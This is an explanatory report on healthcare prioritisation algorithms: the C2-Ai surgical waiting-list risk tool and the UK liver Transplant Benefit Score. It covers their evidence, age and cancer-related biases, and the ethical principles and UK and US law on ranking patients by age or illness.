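The tool scored 0.95 for deaths (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 0.98) and 0.80 for complications, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The original POSSUM had a median score of 0.82 for deaths across 13 studies covered in *Perioperative risk scores*, though those studies involved different patients.

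The score of 0.95 is strong, but it partly reflects the mix of operations. A tool can score well by rating aneurysm repairs as more dangerous than hernia repairs, which surgeons already know, without being able to identify which of two hip patients is at greater risk.

The AUC also does not measure calibration. If the tool doubled every predicted risk, the order of patients and the AUC would stay the same. Some of the pilot's predictions look high. The average predicted risk of death for a hip replacement was 2.6% at St Helens and 2.5% at Warrington, whereas well under 1% of patients normally die soon after a planned hip replacement. A few very ill patients could have raised the averages, but the original POSSUM also overestimated deaths among low-risk patients, and a later version, P-POSSUM, used different weights to correct this.

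Most importantly for a waiting list, the study tested the risk of surgery, not the harm from delay. Each patient had the operation once, after one wait, so nobody could observe what would have happened after a longer or shorter one. People who died or became too ill for surgery while waiting would not appear in the surgical outcomes. The researchers did not report accuracy by age or number of comorbidities. One of them was also the programme's clinical lead and had received support from C2-Ai to attend a conference and an awards event.

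The Imperial College Healthcare pilot in London, from which the thyroid case comes, was much smaller. Jegatheeswaran and Tolley applied the tool to 29 people waiting for thyroid or parathyroid surgery during the pandemic's second wave. Under the national guidance, 27 were P4, so the priority codes barely distinguished between them. The median wait was 18 weeks. After the delay, the median predicted risk of death had risen from 0.5% to 0.6%, and the median predicted risk of complications from 7.3% to 8.6%.

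Both increases were statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the test compared two sets of predictions from the same tool, which adds risk for time waited, so a significant difference was almost inevitable whatever happened to the patients. The pilot did not report their actual outcomes. It also provides little evidence about older patients, since the median age was 48 and three-quarters of patients were 57 or younger.

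### Company claims and independent evaluation

Several organisations repeat the same benefits, including 125 bed-days saved per 1,000 patients, an 8% reduction in emergency admissions and a 27% fall in waits of over a year. Health Innovation North West Coast attributes these figures to an NHS England evaluation.

The first figure seems to have begun as a projection. The project slides identify about 5,000 patients whose predicted risk of complications would rise with a six-month delay. They then assume that 2,500 patients would each stay one extra day in hospital, and count those 2,500 days as saved. The tool had scored about 20,000 patients, so the saving per 1,000 is

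$$\frac{2{,}500}{20{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 125.$$

NHS England may later have measured a saving of the same size, but no such measurement appears to be public.

The fall in year-long waits came within six weeks of the programme's start, according to National Health Executive. If re-ordering alone produced the fall, other patients must have waited longer. But better use of private hospitals could also have allowed more operations. Staff also found that 4% of the pilot's records were duplicates, and deleting these shortens the list without treating anybody. Without similar hospitals for comparison, nobody can tell how much the tool contributed.

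Health Innovation North West Coast also reports that, according to waiting list managers, 98% of surgeons agreed with the tool's way of prioritising. This is hard to reconcile with the 15% of codes that differed, unless surgeons changed their minds after seeing the tool's suggestion. If they did, they may have recognised a mistake or deferred to the software.

Eastern AHSN (2021), a regional NHS innovation body in the east of England, planned a more informative evaluation. It would use the tool at Colchester Hospital and compare the results with those at Ipswich, where staff would carry on as before. The outcomes would include patients' deterioration while waiting and inequalities between groups. The body, since renamed Health Innovation East, hoped to finish by January 2023, according to its *C2-Ai*, but it does not appear to have published any results.

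### Where does the tool stand in 2026?

C2-Ai still has NHS customers. Find Tender's *Maternity and Neonatal Observatory and PTL RiskTriage* (2024) records a contract agreed on 1 October 2024, for which C2-Ai was the only bidder. The company's catalogue price is £100,000 a year. It is unclear how many hospitals now use the scores to decide the order of operations.

In Cheshire and Merseyside, the emphasis seems to have moved towards preparing patients. WiredGov's *Health Innovation North West Coast co-ordinates and evaluates HTAAF programme* (2025) describes three projects that combined risk scores, coaching and remote monitoring. They enrolled 55 people waiting for gallbladder surgery, 145 waiting for chest surgery and eight waiting for urgent heart surgery. The organisers were due to send NHS England their final data at the end of May 2025.

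NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *How AI is transforming patient care and tackling waiting lists* now presents C2-Ai mainly through the Surgery Hero app, which gives advice, monitors patients' health and identifies those who may need earlier treatment. It reports 72% fewer complications in a study of 502 app users, but gives no results by age. For Maureen, a high score might now lead to an exercise plan rather than an earlier date for her hip replacement.

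## Why did the UK liver algorithm favour older patients over younger ones?

The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) ranks most adults waiting for a liver in the UK by how much a transplant is predicted to extend their survival over five years. When a liver becomes available, the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. No doctor can overrule the TBS, whereas surgeons can disregard C2-Ai's score. The TBS tends to rank older people ahead of younger ones, even though younger people usually have more years to gain from a transplant.

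A liver transplant counts as elective unless the patient will die very soon without one, though nobody can schedule it until a donor dies. The list is short, with 781 patients in the 2024–25 annual report from NHS Blood and Transplant, the body that runs organ donation, and waiting on it is far more dangerous than waiting for a hip replacement. But the algorithm's designers had to choose a label and decide how many years of benefit to count, as would any hospital ranking patients by benefit. On Maureen's list, a score with a five-year horizon would count only five of the 20 years of use a healthy 55-year-old would get from a new hip.

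### How the score came to decide who gets a liver

Until March 2018, a donated liver normally went to the transplant centre for the donor's area, and doctors there chose the patient. They decided mainly by need, using the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula based on a few blood tests.

In November 2013, a working group began comparing other systems. Its task was to find the one with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK still judges its scheme by survival from joining the list rather than from the transplant. If a scheme were judged only by survival after surgery, it could score well even if only the healthiest patients received livers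 and the others died waiting.

The group recommended ranking patients by benefit, and the National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018. The scheme covers livers donated after brain death. Livers donated after circulatory death, when the heart has stopped, still go to local centres, where doctors choose the recipient.

The national scheme offers livers first to emergency patients, some children with liver cancer and people who need several organs. For most of the remaining livers, software picks at random between two lists. Nine times in ten it picks the main list, for people with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma (a cancer that starts in the liver), and ranks them by TBS. One time in ten it picks a list for people with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.

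NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. In 2,389 of them, a little over a third, the liver went to a patient selected by TBS ranking.

### Two predictions and a subtraction

The score combines two statistical models fitted to past patients' records. Allen, Taylor and colleagues call them M1 and M2 in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. M1 predicts how long the patient would survive on the list without a transplant, and M2 predicts how long they would survive after receiving the liver on offer. The inputs are 16 facts about the patient, including age, blood test results and any tumours, and six about the donor, such as age and diabetes. A patient's score can therefore change from one liver to the next.

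Write $S_1(t)$ for the chance that the patient is still alive after $t$ days without a transplant, and $S_2(t)$ for the chance with one. The area under each curve gives the average number of days the patient would live within the five years, which contain 1,826 days. The score is the difference between the two areas:

$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{1826} S_2(t)\,dt - \int_0^{1826} S_1(t)\,dt.$$

Neither area can exceed 1,826 days. A patient certain to survive for five years after a transplant gets 1,826 days for the first term, whether they would then live for one more year or 50.

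This cap makes most transplants look about equally successful. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out that about 85% of recipients survive five years, so the first term is about four and a half years for most groups. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the second term, which measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although the designers meant the score to balance need against the results of surgery.

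### How the horizon can reverse the order

Nadia (30) and Robert (65) are hypothetical patients competing for one liver. Without a transplant, Nadia would live for three years and Robert for one. With it, Nadia would live for 30 years and Robert for 15. The table shows how many years each would gain if the score counted survival over different periods.

| Time horizon | Nadia's gain | Robert's gain |
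|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 |
| 10 years | 7 | 9 |
| 15 years | 12 | 14 |
| 17 years | 14 | 14 |
| 20 years | 17 | 14 |
| Lifetime | 27 | 14 |

Over five years, Robert's gain is twice Nadia's, though she would gain almost twice as much as he would over a lifetime. The five-year horizon leaves out the later years of the people who would live longest. A long horizon could cause a different problem in an algorithm that predicts cost, by making dying patients look cheap.

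Doubling the horizon to ten years leaves Robert's two-year lead over Nadia unchanged, because both patients would still be alive ten years after a transplant. Nadia overtakes him only when the horizon is long enough to include the years she would live after his death.

Longer follow-up of real patients also gives a less clear-cut result than the lifetime figures for Nadia and Robert. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared the survival of people who did and didn't have a transplant, and found a gain of 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 at 70 and over. The youngest group gained less than people in their 50s and 60s because they lived longer without a transplant, at 7.6 years against 4.8. But this study also had a time limit and counted only 12.6 years of life after surgery for the youngest recipients,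 so it probably missed much of their benefit.

### How large was the age effect?

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*. They used the ages and blood results of people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between December 2002 and November 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and a UKELD of at least 49, the usual minimum for joining the list. They combined these records with synthetic data (artificial values chosen to be representative of patients) and calculated what the TBS models would predict. The table gives the medians.

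| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups had equally severe liver disease and did not differ on two versions of MELD, a severity score used abroad. Yet the older group's median benefit score was nearly twice the younger group's. Three-quarters of the older patients scored above 1,116, a score that at least three-quarters of the younger patients did not reach.

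Subtracting the survival medians gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. These figures differ slightly from the median scores because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians. Of the older group's 624-day lead, 598 days (about 96%) come from its shorter survival without a transplant (M1), and only 26 come from its longer survival after one.

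The older group's median score is 611 days higher, or about 20 months. If few people in either group would have lived beyond five years without a transplant, a younger recipient who outlived an older one by more than 20 months would gain more life from the transplant. A 35-year-old recipient would probably outlive a 65-year-old by much more than that.

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates highly urgent disease. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times that people under 45 could not score high enough "no matter how ill". Attia and colleagues' results suggest that reaching a high enough score was very hard for younger patients but not always impossible.

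The study calculated scores for patients at one unit, so it shows how age affects the score but not who received livers. It also doesn't show that the predictions were right. Attia and colleagues warn that short follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data may make them inaccurate. For instance, once a patient has a transplant, the data can't show how long they would have survived without it. If doctors before 2018 moved very sick younger people up the list more readily than very sick older people, the younger people left waiting would have been healthier, and M1 would have underestimated the risk of waiting for younger patients.

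### A warning in 2015

A patient group pointed out the problem three years before the scheme began. In official feedback that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group said that capping survival at five years would understate the gain for younger people. It added that the score left out the extra years of life lost when a young person dies, and the harm a long wait does to a career or the chance of having a family. Children had priority for small livers, but young adults would have to compete with everyone else.

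The designers chose a five-year horizon because they didn't have data for a longer period. Narayanan and colleagues think the designers may not have realised how large the age effect would be. Public information about the scheme focused on the inputs, which included age, but a list of inputs doesn't show whether being older raises or lowers a score. The effect of age depended on which outcome the algorithm predicted and the period the prediction covered.

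Patients found it difficult to learn how the score worked. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, discovered by accident that it would decide whether she got a liver. When she asked the NHS to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by a team led by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and one of Attia's co-authors. She saw how much age affected the result, but she had no way to appeal.

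Whether this was label choice bias depends on what the score was for. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as gaining more years of life from donated livers and reducing deaths on the list. The five-year label understates lifetime gain more for younger patients than for older ones, so it is biased against younger patients if the target is years of life gained. But if the target is to prevent deaths over the next few years, the score should prioritise the patients who would die soonest. Whether age should count at all is a separate ethical and legal question.

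### Why did patients with cancer rarely get an offer?

Another fault in the score worked against people with liver cancer, who were older than average. For the first three years, apart from a suspension during the pandemic, they rarely received livers through the TBS ranking. M1 predicted that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

The designers had fitted separate models for patients with and without cancer, because the data on the two groups came from different sources. In Cox regression, the type of model behind the score, the predicted chance of being alive at time $t$ is

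$$S_g(t) = S_{0,g}(t)^{\exp(b_g \cdot x)}.$$

Here $g$ is the patient's group (cancer or no cancer), $S_{0,g}$ is the baseline survival curve for that group, $x$ is the patient's inputs and $b_g$ is the group's weights. Within each group, worse blood results can correctly lower the predicted survival. But a patient who develops cancer moves to a different curve with different weights, and the fitting does not ensure that their predicted survival will fall.

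In an invented example, baseline one-year survival on the waiting list is 70% for people without cancer and 85% for people with it. Cancer patients might do better while waiting because doctors often list them for a tumour while their liver still works fairly well, whereas the others join because their liver is failing. If a patient's poor blood results make the exponent 1.5 in both models, their predicted one-year survival is $0.70^{1.5} = 59\%$ without cancer and $0.85^{1.5} = 78\%$ with it. The higher predicted survival with cancer makes the patient's need look smaller and lowers their benefit score.

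Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. They seem unlikely to have been younger. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the median age at joining the list between 2017 and 2025 was 61 for people with this cancer and 54 for people with chronic liver disease. The score could therefore favour older people in general while disadvantaging an older group with an additional serious illness.

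The fault was hard to spot because the weights in each model could look sensible on their own. To find it, analysts had to enter the same patient into both models and compare the results. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a benefit score that avoids the switch between curves by using a single model for both groups.

Attia and colleagues called the output implausible in a 2023 letter to The Lancet, and Prasad and colleagues replied. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, the reply argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify a lower priority for some of them, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should lengthen anyone's predicted survival without a transplant, since the return of cancer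 after surgery should affect M2 instead.

On 4 October 2022, NHS Blood and Transplant updated the weights and baseline curves. On 23 May 2023, it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for people without cancer. Neither change removed the five-year cap. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), seven patient organisations were still asking whether the update had helped people with cancer. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's 20s or 30s.

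### Did the scheme prevent deaths?

The main defence of the score is that fewer people died waiting. Allen and colleagues first tested it by simulation, using patients whose records were not used to fit the models. They compared the recorded allocation with rankings by M1 alone, M2 alone and the two combined, counting deaths on the list and years of life. The combined score performed best. They later found that, after the scheme began, deaths on the list fell (p < 0.0001) and survival from listing improved (p = 0.005), while survival after transplant did not get worse.

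Their results cover the first two years, and the later figures from NHS Blood and Transplant are less impressive. The table shows outcomes for adult elective patients one year after they joined the list, excluding the few who left it for other reasons.

| Joined the list in | Had a transplant | Died or became too ill | Still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 71% | 11% | 14% |
| 2018–19 | 74% | 6% | 16% |
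| 2019–20 | 70% | 8% | 19% |
| 2020–21 | 61% | 12% | 20% |
| 2021–22 | 59% | 9% | 27% |
| 2022–23 | 60% | 9% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 61% | 8% | 26% |

In the three years before the scheme, 10.9% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 8.6% since. Within two years of joining, the difference is smaller, with 12.9% before the scheme and 11.1% since. The pandemic probably explains the jump in 2020–21. The improvement in the later years came even though a smaller share of patients had a transplant within a year, so the livers may well have gone to people in greater danger.

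It is less certain that the score itself prevented deaths. The UK moved from local to national sharing on the day it introduced the score, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this allowed livers to reach very sick patients in areas that previously had too few donor livers. A national list ranked by UKELD might have prevented some of the same deaths.

There is also a good argument for treating older patients first if M1 is right about them. The score compares a transplant now with no transplant, but a younger patient who can survive for 861 days may get a liver later. If Robert gets the first liver and Nadia gets another a year later, both live for many years, whereas Robert may well die waiting if Nadia goes first.

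That argument works only if Nadia's turn comes. New patients join the list all the time, and if enough of them are older people with higher scores, she may keep waiting until she is close to death. The same thing could happen to Maureen under a surgeon who always takes simple cases first. Even if Nadia survives, she may spend years too ill to work or sleep, and the score gives no weight to that.

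### How much longer did younger patients wait?

Attia and colleagues report that the scheme redirected livers from younger to older patients and that death rates became equal across ages. This suggests that older people had previously been more likely to die waiting. NHS Blood and Transplant also found a significant change in the ages of people who received livers donated after brain death (p = 0.00066). An ageing list doesn't explain the shift, because the ages of people joining the list didn't change significantly and their median stayed between 54 and 56.

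The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60. Before 2018, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than the over-60s, according to Social Care Today, citing the same BBC investigation.

The headline allows a rough estimate of each group's wait under the new scheme. If younger patients waited four times as long as the over-60s, and the difference was 156 days, the over-60s waited about 52 days and the younger patients about 208. Compared with before 2018, the older group's wait would have fallen by about 80 days and the younger group's would have risen by about 36. These figures are approximate because "four times" is probably rounded. NHS Blood and Transplant told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

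Doctors can partly make up for the score by giving younger patients livers donated after circulatory death, which PSC Support's *NLOS* calls a lifeline for some people with PSC. The ages of people receiving these livers changed significantly after 2018 (p = 0.039). But these livers have about twice the risk of failing, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, so a younger patient may avoid a long wait only by accepting a riskier transplant.

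### The 2025 review

In 2025, a committee reviewed whether to keep or change the scheme, and the British Liver Trust, a charity, said the committee would consider the views of patients and the public. The seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked the committee to consider years of life gained beyond the five-year cap, re-examine the weight given to age and include quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 27, described planning suicide after waiting a couple of years.

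In its draft report, the committee recommended replacing the current score. PSC Support summarised the main proposals in its response of 29 September 2025. The new score would be simpler and rank patients by need, adding quality of life and other clinical facts to UKELD. A single system would cover people with cancer, variant syndromes and other liver disease, and patients would be able to see their scores and appeal. The committee also said that the new scheme should not use age as an "unadjusted variable".

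The recommendation on age could matter more to younger patients than the switch to a need-based score. The present score already ranks people mostly by predicted survival without a transplant, so a need-based score that kept M1 and its weight for age would rank them in much the same order. By contrast, the younger and older patients in the Edinburgh study had the same median UKELD score.

NHS Blood and Transplant has since moved from reviewing the scheme to planning its replacement. In November 2025, its statisticians were studying the likely effects of the recommendations (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next phase. Rowe is a critic of the current score and one of Attia's co-authors. No start date for a new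 score appears to be public, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still says the national scheme uses the TBS to rank elective patients.

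## When is it unfair or unlawful to rank patients by age or illness?

The committee that reviewed the UK liver score recommended against using age as an "unadjusted variable", which would still allow age to count in other ways. A hospital can use age for at least three purposes, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

A surgeon can treat age as evidence of clinical risk, because an anaesthetic is on average more dangerous at 80 than at 45. Age is then a substitute for measures such as heart and kidney function, and the better the hospital measures those, the less age adds. A hospital can also use age to estimate how many years a patient will have to benefit from the operation. Better tests of fitness don't remove this use, since a very fit 80-year-old will still probably die sooner than a very fit 45-year-old. Finally, a hospital can count age as a reason in itself, for instance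 because a 45-year-old has lived fewer years. Someone who believes this would favour the 45-year-old even if both patients had ten years left.

Chronic illness can enter a ranking in the same ways. Heart failure, for example, is evidence that an operation or a delay will be riskier. It may also limit how long the patient benefits from the operation or how well they feel afterwards. Some people also treat illness as a reason in itself to rank a patient higher or lower. They may think that decades of illness give a patient a stronger claim to relief, or that a patient whose drinking damaged their liver has a weaker one.

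The public seems to accept predictions about medical outcomes much more readily than judgements about a person's worth. In *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* (2025), Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues surveyed 172 UK adults online about allocating donor livers. Of those asked about a patient whose immune system was likely to reject the organ, 91.9% accepted giving that patient lower priority, compared with 69.8% of those asked about a patient who probably wouldn't take the necessary medicines. Only 21.2% of the whole sample thought a patient's predicted contribution to society should count.

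### Five principles and two patients

Owen is 45 and Grace is 80. Both need a new heart valve, and Grace also has lung disease. The hospital has one operating slot this week. The figures in this example are invented. Quality of life ranges from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health).

| | Owen (45) | Grace (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without the operation | 5 years | 2 years |
| Survival with the operation | 30 years | 8 years |
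| Quality of life without it | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Quality of life with it | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Under the principle of **greatest need**, Grace goes first because she is more ill and will die sooner without surgery. Her age matters only as evidence of how ill she is. The weakness of this principle is that it leaves out what the operation achieves, so Grace would still go first if a new valve gave her one extra month.

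**Greatest benefit.** If the hospital ranks patients by years of life gained, Owen goes first, because he would gain 25 years and Grace would gain six. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues distinguish this from "utility", which is how long a patient survives after treatment, regardless of how long they would have survived without it. Owen also comes first on utility, but the two measures can rank patients differently, since a patient who would have lived a long time anyway has high utility and little benefit.

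**Quality-adjusted life years.** A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its quality, so two years at 0.5 count as much as one year in full health. If a patient would live $T_0$ years at quality $q_0$ without treatment and $T_1$ years at quality $q_1$ with it, the gain is

$$T_1 q_1 - T_0 q_0.$$

Owen gains $30 \times 0.9 - 5 \times 0.6 = 24$ QALYs and Grace gains $8 \times 0.7 - 2 \times 0.3 = 5$, so Owen goes first again.

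QALYs don't always disadvantage older people. In his 1985 paper *Economics of coronary artery bypass grafting*, which did much to establish QALYs in Britain, the economist Alan Williams estimated that a hip replacement, an operation mostly for older patients, cost about £750 per QALY, compared with £14,000 for dialysis in hospital. Health services still use QALYs mainly to decide which treatments to fund rather than which patient to treat first.

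The sums for Owen and Grace compare having the operation with never having it, but most people on an elective list will have their operation, and the hospital decides only when. Suppose that a new hip would raise Maureen's quality of life by 0.4 and Daniel's by 0.3. If they wait six more months, Maureen loses $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ QALYs and Daniel loses $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, however long each of them lives afterwards. If the two operations take the same time, a hospital that wanted the most QALYs would treat Maureen first.

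Patients' remaining life expectancy matters only when waiting could kill them or do lasting damage, or when the list is so long that some people never reach the front. Otherwise, a score based on lifetime benefit gives younger people too much priority, even if the aim is to produce as much health as possible.

### Do QALYs discriminate against disabled people?

The philosopher John Harris made the best-known objection in *QALYfying the value of life* (1987). Suppose that two 45-year-olds would each gain 25 years from an operation. One would live those years at a quality of 0.9, and the other, who has a lasting disability unrelated to the operation, would live them at 0.6. The gains are 22.5 and 15 QALYs, so ranking by QALYs puts the disabled patient second. Harris called this double jeopardy because the disability, which has already made the patient's life harder, also makes the patient less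 likely to be saved.

Peter Singer and colleagues replied in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation* (1995) by asking what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would turn out to be disabled. Most of us would give up some length of life for better health, so they argued that we would choose the system that produced the most QALYs. But the person in that thought experiment gets better health in return for the lost years, whereas when a hospital chooses between two patients, one loses the years and the other gets the benefit.

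In *Incorporating societal concerns for fairness in numerical valuations of health programmes* (1999), Erik Nord and colleagues suggested counting each added year of life equally for anyone who wants to live it. Both 45-year-olds would then score 25. This removes the double jeopardy, but an operation that saved the disabled patient's life and also cured the disability would score no higher than one that only saved their life.

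The quality weights are also disputed, because researchers usually get them by asking the general public to imagine living with a condition, and people who have the condition often rate their lives higher. Using those higher ratings would narrow the gap between the two 45-year-olds, but wouldn't close it unless both lives scored the same.

The US Congress acted on this objection in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The ban applies to coverage, so it doesn't determine how a hospital may order its waiting list.

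### Fair innings and equal claims

According to the **fair innings** argument, everyone should have the chance to live for a reasonable span, perhaps 70 years. If a hospital can't save everyone, people who haven't reached that age should come before people who have. Harris set out this argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), though he had doubts about it. Owen is 45 and Grace is 80, so Owen would go first. Unlike the argument from benefit, this one puts Owen first even if Grace would live longer after the operation.

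Williams proposed a more gradual version in *Intergenerational equity* (1997). He measured a person's innings in lifetime QALYs and gave more weight to people who could expect a low total. This can help older people with chronic illness. Someone who has lived for 80 years at a quality of 0.5 has had 40 QALYs, fewer than Owen has had if he was in full health until now, and so could go ahead of him.

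Persad (2019), a legal scholar, defends a related view he calls lifetime justice. Under this view, both the years a patient would gain and the years they have already lived matter.

Putting patients last because of age is often compared to doing so because of race, but the philosopher Norman Daniels argued in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that the two differ because everyone who lives long enough is both young and old. A rule that favours the young treats people unequally at any one moment but can treat them equally over their whole lives. Marginal Revolution's *Optimizing Kidney Allocation* (2010) asked whether older kidney patients who opposed a scheme that favoured the young would have objected to it when they were younger. The argument is weakest when such a rule is first introduced, because a patient who is already 80 loses priority without having had the advantage at 45.

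Harris's own doubts led him to a different principle, that anyone who wants to go on living loses everything by dying, whether they would have had six more years or 25. On this principle, Owen and Grace have equal claims, and the hospital should toss a coin or go by time waited. *Age Should Not Be Considered in the Allocation of Deceased Donor Kidneys* (Ross and Thistlethwaite, 2012) similarly argues that adults who need a transplant should have an equal chance of a kidney, but not necessarily of one that will last equally long.

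Few people would toss a coin if Grace stood to gain only a week, so this principle probably needs a minimum benefit. Ranking by time waited also favours patients who can survive a longer wait. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US rules for sharing organs, made this point about its own queue in its *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012). Here, ranking by time waited would favour Owen, who has five years, over Grace, who has two.

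All three principles that put Owen first depend on predictions or judgements about a patient's whole life. For routine surgery that nearly everyone on the list will eventually have, need and the harm from delay seem better ways to decide the order. Neither requires the hospital to value one patient's remaining years above another's.

### Age under the UK Equality Act

The *Equality Act 2010* applies in England, Scotland and Wales. Parliament doesn't appear to have changed the tests described here by December 2026. Section 13, on direct discrimination, forbids a service to treat someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as age, race or disability. Age is the only protected characteristic for which a hospital can defend direct discrimination by showing that it is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

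The ban on age discrimination in services began on 1 October 2012. Ministers considered special exceptions for health care but decided against them because exceptions might have protected bad practice as well as good (UK Government, 2011). Any adult patient, young or old, can therefore challenge an age-based rule in court. Someone in their 20s could in principle challenge the liver score.

In *Implementing a ban on age discrimination in the NHS* (2012), the Department of Health advised hospitals to approach the defence in two stages. The hospital first has to identify a real and legitimate aim, such as getting services to the people who most need them. Saving money can be part of the aim but is not enough alone. The hospital then has to show, with evidence, that its rule achieves the aim and that no less discriminatory approach would achieve it. It needs a stronger case when the harm to the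 patient is more serious.

The department gave cervical screening as an example that would probably pass. At the time, the NHS invited women aged 25 to 49 every three years and women aged 50 to 64 every five, because the younger group had a higher risk of the disease. But the department also told staff not to use age as a "proxy for the proper assessment of individual need". The two statements are consistent if age can guide decisions about populations but not replace the assessment of individual patients. The NHS used age as a proxy for need when it shared out money between areas, where nobody can assess each resident, whereas a surgeon can examine a patient like Maureen.

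A predictive model falls in between, since it scores individuals using averages from past patients. If Maureen's hospital includes age because it improves the prediction of surgical risk, it has a reasonable defence. That defence is weaker if the hospital could measure frailty directly but doesn't. Using age to estimate years gained is harder to justify on a hip list, where the order barely affects how many years of benefit each patient gets. A fair-innings rule would be the hardest to defend, because it doesn't use age as evidence of any clinical fact. No court appears to have ruled on any of these uses in a waiting-list algorithm.

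Rules that don't mention age can also break the law if they put an age group at a disadvantage and the hospital can't justify them. A rule that moved people with jobs up the list would disadvantage most pensioners. The UK Government's consultation listed a similar practice among bad uses of age: failing to refer people outside working age for treatment that is mainly, but not only, for working-age adults.

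### Chronic illness and disability under the same Act

The Act defines disability as a physical or mental impairment that has a substantial, long-term effect on someone's ability to carry out everyday activities. Many people with chronic illness meet this definition, whether or not they think of themselves as disabled. Maureen's heart failure and hip condition probably both qualify as disabilities.

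A hospital that put Maureen last simply because she was disabled would have no defence. More often, it would put her last because of something her disability causes, such as a longer operation. The Legal Action Group's *Introduction and statutory machinery* explains that, under section 15, unfavourable treatment because of "something arising in consequence of" a disability is unlawful unless the hospital can justify it, or didn't know about the disability and couldn't reasonably have known.

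The surgeon who always took simple cases first would need that justification. Giving 104 more people a new hip each year is a better aim than saving money. But the hospital would still have to explain why it couldn't set aside a few slots each week for complex cases. Doing so would preserve most of the extra operations and stop patients like Maureen from waiting indefinitely. The hospital also has a duty to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, which might include a longer slot.

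Under section 13, a younger patient can complain that a hospital treated older patients better, but someone who isn't disabled can't complain that it treated a disabled person better. If a score underrates people with chronic illness, a hospital therefore takes less legal risk by giving them extra priority than by giving it to the over-75s, which it would have to justify.

### What does the public sector equality duty add?

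Under section 149, public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. A hospital has to consider how a ranking tool affects these aims before adopting it and while using it, even if no patient complains.

The leading case on software is *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), which concerned a police trial of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached the duty because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the force.

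The same reasoning probably applies to a hospital trust that buys a risk score. The published results for C2-Ai's tool give no breakdown by age or number of illnesses. A trust that relied on them without doing its own checks could breach the duty even if the tool turned out to be fair.

### US federal law

The Age Discrimination Act of 1975 forbids age discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. Its exceptions are wide. Eidelson (2013), in *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act*, works through the one most relevant to ranking patients. Under regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), a hospital may use age if

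- age stands in for some other characteristic,
- the hospital needs to know that characteristic for its normal operation or to meet an aim set by statute,
- age is a reasonable measure of it, and
- measuring it directly for each person would be impractical.

HHS illustrated the limits with a hypothetical medical school that rejects applicants aged 35 and over because younger graduates will practise for longer. The school can't measure length of career directly, and age is a reasonable guide to it. But HHS concluded that the school would break the law, because its basic purpose is to train competent doctors, not to maximise the years they work. A hospital that ranked hip patients by how long they would use the new joint might face the same objection.

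The Act also permits "reasonable factors other than age". If diagnosis and predicted cost were reasonable factors, a hospital could rank people by them, and older people would have no claim under this Act even though they lost out more often. In Britain, the hospital would have to justify the effect on older people.

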